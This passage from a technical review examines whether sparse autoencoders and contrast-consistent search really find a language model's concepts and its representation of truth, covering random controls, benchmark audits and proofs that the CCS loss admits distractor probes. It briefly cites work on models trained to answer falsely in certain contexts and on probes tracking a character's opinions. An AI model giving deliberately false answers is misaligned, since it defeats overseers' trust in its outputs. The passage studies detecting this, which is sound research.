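A defender could also question whether the artificial data were harder than real activations. Korznikov and colleagues argue that real features are correlated, which should make real activations harder. But their artificial activations had one active feature for every five dimensions. If the right L0 for Gemma 2 2B is about 200, its activations are less crowded, with one active feature for every 11 or 12 dimensions. The comparison is rough, but if the artificial task was harder, failure on it is weak evidence about real models.

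In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) offer a standard artificial dataset meant to be more realistic. Its features vary in frequency, and many belong to a hierarchy, in which a feature such as "poodle" could be active only when "dog" is. They describe it as a lower bound, since an SAE that fails on data built with concepts as directions is unlikely to work on a real model. SAEs trained on this data also give poor probes, as they do on language models. Poor probing on a real model is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks concept directions, because it also occurs when the directions are known to exist.

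Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on this benchmark. The average similarity between planted and learned features was 0.64 or 0.83 for TopK, depending on L0, and between 0.31 and 0.50 for the other three. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained 35 SAEs, including BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, on a version of the same data with the benchmark's recommended settings. Their similarity scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The two papers calculate similarity differently, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the difference is a reason to suspect that training settings contributed to the three designs' poor results.

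### SAEs with random parts

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues used random controls. They trained SAEs with some parts fixed at random values and compared them with normal SAEs:

- A frozen decoder gives every latent a random direction that never changes. The encoder can still learn when to use each latent.
- A frozen encoder makes each latent respond to a random pattern. Only its threshold and its decoder direction can change.
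- A soft-frozen decoder starts with random directions and lets them move, but only while their cosine similarity to the starting point stays at 0.8 or more.

They report that these controls nearly matched normal SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing with a single latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. In the interpretability test, one language model describes a latent and another uses the description to predict which texts activate it. The editing test tries to change one fact about a subject, such as which country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there.

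These figures are for the best of the three controls on each measure. The full results for BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B are less even.

| Version | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal SAE | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |
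| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |

The frozen decoder came closest to normal SAEs at probing but did badly at editing, and the soft-frozen decoder did the reverse. Across the models and layers tested, normal SAEs were significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on single-latent probing and editing, so the claim that the controls match them is exaggerated.

The soft-frozen control is also less random than it sounds. If a latent starts in a random direction r, and a concept's direction c is at right angles to r, the latent can move to 0.8r + 0.6c and stay within the limit. Its cosine similarity to the concept is then 0.6, compared with a typical value of about 0.02 for two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random start has practically no chance of being within 0.8 of a given concept, but a latent may not need to get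 that close to be useful. They also tried stricter limits. At 0.95, where the similarity to such a concept can't exceed about 0.31, the editing score was 0.681, which is lower than before but still not far below the normal SAE's score. The objection therefore weakens their result but doesn't overturn it.

In the other layer and model, normal SAEs had editing scores between 0.51 and 0.53, and the controls between 0.48 and 0.52. The score is the average of two parts, one for changing the chosen fact and one for leaving the others alone. An edit that did nothing would score 0 on the first part and 1 on the second, for an average of 0.5. Neither kind of SAE did much better than that, so their similar scores are almost no evidence of what the normal SAEs had learned.

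The single-latent probing result is more troubling. Guessing would score 0.5. The normal SAE beat that by 0.221 and the frozen decoder by 0.192, so close to 90 percent of the gain was available without learned directions. With more than 70,000 latents, one will often happen to respond to the right texts. TopK's success with planted features didn't carry over to real activations either, where its frozen versions were again competitive with the normal one.

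Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict against SAEs. That seems right, because the controls show that a good score on these measures is weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's concepts, but they don't show that SAEs haven't found them.

### SAEs on random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomized the language model instead of the SAE. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 7 billion weights and replaced the trained weights with random ones in several ways. A model like this has learned nothing, so its activations can't contain learned concepts. They trained SAEs on these activations and had a language model describe 100 latents from each SAE, then use the descriptions to judge which highlighted tokens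 had activated each latent.

In many cases the descriptions worked about as well for random models as for trained ones, especially among the larger models. Heap and colleagues also ran a control that replaced each occurrence of a word with new random noise, so two occurrences of "cat" had nothing in common. Scores in this control were close to chance. The measure can therefore detect a complete lack of structure, but it often doesn't show whether the structure comes from training.

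Defenders of SAEs replied that the automatic scoring was at fault. Even a random network gives the same word similar activations each time, so an SAE can learn a latent that responds only to that word. A latent that is active only on the word "nature" is easy to describe and check, so it scores high even though it reveals nothing about what the model has learned.

Heap and colleagues' own measurements support this reply. They calculated how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of trained models, as one would expect if latents there stood for more abstract concepts, but stayed low in random models. They write that their result does not imply that SAEs on trained models fail to find meaningful features. They also cite two earlier studies in which SAEs distinguished trained from random models, one with a single-layer language model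 and the other with models that had learned chess.

The reply is a good defense of SAEs, but if single-word latents can produce a high interpretability score, then the high scores that researchers had reported for SAEs on trained models are weaker evidence too. Anyone who blames the measure for an unfavorable result also has to stop using it to support SAEs, or find a version that passes the random control.

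Random language models don't explain Korznikov and colleagues' results, though, because their experiment used a trained one. Some latents in their partly random SAEs responded to fairly abstract things, such as expressions about future events and deadlines. The trained model's activations may already have grouped texts by meaning, and even a random direction could pick up some of those groups.

### Auditing the measures

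Chanin's paper is a broader check of SAEBench, a popular collection of tests for comparing SAEs. To measure how much scores vary by chance, Chanin ran each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the test's seed. Chanin then used the spread to calculate how far apart two SAEs' scores must be for a single run of each to be good evidence of a difference.

| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
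|---|---|---|
| Probing on 113 datasets, five latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Probing on 5 datasets, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

Korznikov and colleagues' probing scores of 0.72 and 0.69 differ by about as much as chance could produce in single runs. They averaged over three seeds, which reduces the noise. But Chanin's thresholds account only for noise in the test itself, and retraining the SAE adds more.

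The last two measures in the table have worse problems than noise. In spurious correlation removal, the tester trains a probe on biased data, for example with only male doctors, then deletes the latents most closely linked to gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. In targeted probe perturbation, the tester deletes the latents that matter most for recognizing one category, such as a profession, and checks that probes for the other categories still work. Chanin trained four SAEs and tested them repeatedly during training. With 500 latents deleted, both scores fell as training went on, which, taken at face value, would mean that the SAEs were better before they had learned much.

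Chanin checked the metrics more directly by using the SynthSAEBench data to build a perfect SAE, whose latents were the planted features themselves. On spurious correlation removal, at the standard setting of 10 latents, this SAE scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 latents, better SAEs tended to get lower scores. Probing did much better, and its scores generally rose with the true quality of the SAE. But with 16 latents, nearly every SAE scored above 0.99 at detecting single features, even though their similarity to the planted features varied widely.

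Chanin also compared four versions of the Matryoshka design that differed in one setting, training each version with three seeds. On several measures, the best version was different for each seed.

Because of these faults, a small gain on a noisy measure may be luck, and a real improvement may not show up. If a new SAE does badly on spurious correlation removal, its inventors have good reason to blame the measure, because a perfect SAE does badly on it too. That result is much better evidence than the usual complaint that a benchmark is unfair.

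The same defense is much weaker for the negative probing results. The audit's most reliable measure was the 113-dataset one from Kantamneni and colleagues' study, in which SAEs did worse than ordinary probes. Chanin attributes its reliability to the number of datasets and more careful probe fitting. The audit didn't cover AxBench or the test on harmful prompts, so complaints about those measures need separate evidence.

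## Proofs that better tuning cannot help: the search for a truth direction

Someone defending a method can always suggest another learning rate or seed, but a proof can sometimes cover every setting at once. If a wrong solution has as low a loss as the right one, minimizing the loss more effectively may not find the right one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give one such proof, showing that training favors a wrong dictionary when L0 is too low. An earlier proof concerns contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method for finding what a language model represents as true.

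### How CCS works

A probe trained on statements that people have labelled true or false might learn what people believe instead of what the model has worked out, and nobody can label questions that are too hard for people. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, therefore replaced the labels with a rule of logic, that a statement and its negation can't both be true. CCS has four steps:

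1. Write each yes-no question twice, once with each answer: "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run both versions through the model and record the activations.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". Without this normalization, a probe could succeed just by recognizing the word "Yes".
4. Train a linear probe to turn the two activations into probabilities, p⁺ and p⁻, that each version is true.

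The probe's loss for one pair is

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second penalizes a probe that avoids committing itself by answering 0.5 to everything. Some invented pairs show how this works:

| Pair | p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Bad (both versions probably true) | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
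| Undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

After training, the probe answers "yes" if the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ is above 0.5.

A probe that gave the cat question 0.1 and 0.9 would also have a loss of 0.01, although it would be wrong. Burns and colleagues knew that the loss doesn't distinguish a truth detector from a falsehood detector, and they used the test labels to decide which one they had. But they thought few other features in a model would be as consistent as truth.

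The results were encouraging. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2 percent of the time, compared with 67.2 percent for asking the model directly and 83.7 percent for logistic regression trained with labels. When the prompt began with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model's direct answers, UnifiedQA's, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while CCS stayed above 82 percent.

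### Any feature can have a perfect score

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss does not favor truth over other properties. Their construction can start with any two-valued property of the questions, however irrelevant. For example, if someone adds the word "banana" to half of the questions and "shed" to the other half, the construction defines a probe that gives p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for every banana question, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 for every shed question.

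| Question | Added word | Truth probe (p⁺, p⁻) | Word probe (p⁺, p⁻) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | banana | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Are dogs mammals? | shed | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | banana | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Is 2 + 2 = 5? | shed | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

In every row, each probe's two probabilities add up to one and the smaller is zero, so both terms of the loss are zero, the lowest possible value. The word probe answers "yes" to all banana questions and "no" to all shed questions, but it has the same loss as a perfect truth probe.

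Real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, so Farquhar and colleagues proved a second theorem that applies to any trained probe. Their proof replaces each probability p with 1 − p on any chosen set of questions. A pair of 0.9 and 0.2, for example, becomes 0.1 and 0.8. The pair's sum changes from 0.1 above 1 to 0.1 below 1, so the first term of the loss is unchanged. Farquhar and colleagues slightly corrected the second term, because the original formula rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1. With that correction, the second term also stays the same. By choosing which questions to flip, one can therefore turn any probe into one that gives any desired set of answers at the same loss.

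### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems show only that such probes exist, not that a linear probe can represent them or that training would find one. They therefore ran experiments, mainly on the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, with 50 seeds per method.

In the first, the task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative. CCS did well with ordinary prompts, but when "Banana" was added to half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest, its accuracy fell to about 50 percent, which is chance. Many of the probes instead detected which word had been added, with 100 percent accuracy. So did the standard techniques of k-means clustering and principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which data vary most. Logistic regression with labels still worked, so the activations still contained the information about the reviews.

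To do this, a linear probe needs a direction for the combination of word and answer, such as "banana with positive, or shed with negative". A probe that detected only the word "banana" would have a high loss, because both versions of a question contain the same added word and would get equal probabilities. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) argue in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* that models have directions for such combinations, and that the normalization in CCS removes the direction for the answer but not the directions for these combinations.

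A second experiment used a more realistic distraction. The prompt described a character called Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, then gave her opinion of the review, which the researchers had chosen at random. CCS predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the real sentiment badly. In a third experiment, the prompt's examples presented Alice as an anti-capitalist who gives wrong answers about companies, but the prompt never gave her opinion on the text being classified. Almost half of the CCS probes matched Alice's answers on texts about companies, while remaining fairly accurate on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly stayed accurate in this experiment.

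The effect varied between models. A model trained to follow instructions needed several repetitions of Alice's explicit opinion before its probes followed it reliably, and the anti-capitalist prompt did not mislead its probes. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes in the second experiment may not represent Alice's beliefs, and might only detect whether the word in her opinion matches the word in the answer.

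### What training finds in practice

Defenders can fairly answer that a proof about what the loss permits doesn't show what training finds. Burns and colleagues had some evidence that training finds something related to truth. A CCS probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8 percent across their datasets, including ones on quite different tasks, and a probe for some quirk of the reviews shouldn't transfer so well. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, trained models to give false answers in certain contexts. Probes trained on the truthful contexts, both with and without labels, generalized well to the untruthful ones, at least in the middle layers.

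It is less clear that the CCS loss deserves the credit. Scott Emmons pointed out in 2023 that PCA on the differences between paired activations was about 97 to 98 percent as accurate as CCS in the original experiments, so the pairs themselves may do most of the work. Laurito and colleagues' algebra helps explain this. Let X and Y be the positions of a pair's two activations along some direction. PCA chooses the direction with the largest variance of X − Y, which after normalization is

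E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY]

The first two terms are large when the positions are far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term adds to the total when X and Y have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. PCA therefore selects for much the same properties as CCS, and both favour whichever contrast is most prominent in the activations.

Roger (2023) found in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* that random, untrained probes averaged 75 percent accuracy on some easy datasets, partly because the tester is allowed to swap all the answers if accuracy is below 50 percent. CCS was clearly better, and Burns replied that going from 75 to 95 percent removes four-fifths of the errors. But on new data, the loss of the trained probes was sometimes above 0.2, which is what a probe would get by answering 0.4 every time, so their accuracy can't have come from satisfying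 the rule of logic very well.

Roger also ran CCS repeatedly, requiring each new probe to be at right angles to all earlier ones, and found at least 20 with similar accuracy. Roger took this to mean that there are many truth-like features. Burns suspected that the 20 probes classify statements in nearly the same way. If so, it hardly matters which one training produces, unlike with the banana probe, which gives different answers.

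Some of Roger's findings support blaming the implementation. The original code had major bugs, and using an earlier layer of GPT-J made CCS much less sensitive to distracting text at the end of the prompt. But Farquhar and colleagues tried other layers of Chinchilla, and the probes tracked Alice's opinion in all of them.

### Changing the normalization

Laurito and colleagues proposed a fix called cluster normalization. They average the two activations in each pair, which should cancel whatever differs between the two versions, including truth. They then cluster these averages, so that banana questions are in one group and shed questions in another, and normalize each cluster separately. Within the banana cluster, every "positive" activation contains the same banana-with-positive component, and subtracting the cluster's average removes it.

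The table gives accuracy on film reviews for Mistral-7B.

| Distraction | CCS | CCS, repaired | PCA | PCA, repaired | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Alice's opinion | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.85 |

The repair helps substantially because the new activations no longer contain a usable direction for the wrong answer. The loss is unchanged, so Farquhar and colleagues' theorems still hold for the repaired method. A defender who said that normalization was part of the problem would have been right.

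Laurito and colleagues also found that distractions had less effect than Farquhar's team had reported. In Mistral, only a few ordinary CCS probes followed Alice's stated opinion, though most performed at chance on the reviews. In a topic-classification experiment, they could not reproduce the earlier failure in any of three models.

The repair, cluster normalization, did not make CCS less sensitive to prompts. On a set of claims designed to exploit common misconceptions, CCS alone was right 66 percent of the time with a plain prompt and 76 percent with one that introduced a careful Professor Smith. With cluster normalization, it was right 65 and 76 percent of the time. Someone who knows the right answers can use them to pick the better prompt, but CCS was meant for questions whose answers nobody knows.

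In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested CCS, PCA and several newer methods on more natural distractions. On a dataset of political statements from a fact-checking website, the labels from nearly every method matched the statements' political leaning better than their factual accuracy, even when the prompt asked about accuracy. On mathematics problems, saying that a character agreed with one of the solutions lowered most methods' accuracy by over 10 percentage points, while changing the tense of a solution lowered it by less than two points for most methods. In a smaller set of experiments, cluster normalization did not change the overall conclusion.

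### Whether extra constraints could single out truth

Burns and colleagues suggested adding more rules of logic to the loss. For instance, joining a true statement and a false one with "and" gives a false statement, and this rule could help tell a truth detector from a falsehood detector without labels. A banana probe would probably fail such tests. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because a language model can represent what other people believe, and a sensible character's beliefs would follow the same rules. This is a conjecture, and their theorems do not cover losses with additional rules.

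Canavan and colleagues tried a different constraint. They added to the CCS loss labelled examples of an easy task, comparing the sizes of numbers, hoping the labels would exclude irrelevant features. This and their other combined methods sometimes helped, but none helped reliably. They did not test more elaborate rules of logic, so that proposal is still open.

### Three claims about an optimum

People who say that a method's training goal is flawed may mean quite different things. Suppose a truth probe and a banana probe are the only candidates, with these invented losses:

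| Claim | Truth probe's loss | Banana probe's loss | Effect of a better search |
|---|---|---|---|
| The optimum is wrong | 0.05 | 0.02 | Finds the banana probe more reliably |
| The optimum is right but hard to reach | 0.02 | 0.05 | Finds the truth probe more reliably |
| The optimum is not unique | 0.02 | 0.02 | May find either |

If the optimum is wrong, more seeds or a better learning rate can only make the result worse. Changing a setting that is part of the objective can still help, as raising L0 does for an SAE. Farquhar and colleagues did not prove that CCS has this problem, since in their construction a truth probe can tie for the lowest loss. But among linear probes for a particular model and dataset, the banana probe may well have a lower loss than the truth probe. Researchers could check this by training a probe with labels and comparing its CCS loss with that of the banana probe.

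Blaming the tuning is reasonable when the right optimum is hard to reach. Burns and colleagues ran CCS ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss, while Farquhar and colleagues reported all 50 seeds. A defender of CCS could object that the lowest-loss probe might have ignored the anti-capitalist Alice, since only about half of the probes followed her. Publishing each probe's loss beside its answers would show whether it did. The objection can't explain the banana result, where accuracy on the reviews was at chance.

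Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tested the search more directly. Over 30 seeds, CCS always scored 100 percent on one dataset of comparisons, but on a test of whether one sentence follows from another it averaged 71 percent with a standard deviation of 14. They rewrote the goal so that a computer can solve it exactly, with no random starting point. The new version looks for a direction along which the two activations in a pair nearly cancel, relative to how much the activations vary along it. Its accuracy was similar to that of CCS, so the search was probably not what limited CCS. The results were unreliable on datasets whose pairs failed to isolate a single contrasting feature, and the apparent difficulty of the search came at least partly from having several candidates to choose between.

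Farquhar and colleagues proved that the optimum is not unique for probes of unrestricted form. Tuning can then change which solution training finds, but a lower loss can't show whether the new solution is better. Fry et al. (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, tuned a setting in an alternative loss and tentatively found higher test accuracy than with CCS. Measuring that accuracy takes labels, so the same tuning isn't possible on questions nobody can answer. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* shows that CCS can fail on unbalanced datasets and notes that the original experiments all used balanced ones. Without labels, a user can't be sure that the data are balanced.

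A user could tune CCS on easier questions with known answers and hope that the same settings work on the hard ones. Theorems about the loss don't rule this out. Whether it works depends on which features are prominent in the hard questions, and researchers can estimate that only by testing on similar questions whose answers they can eventually check.
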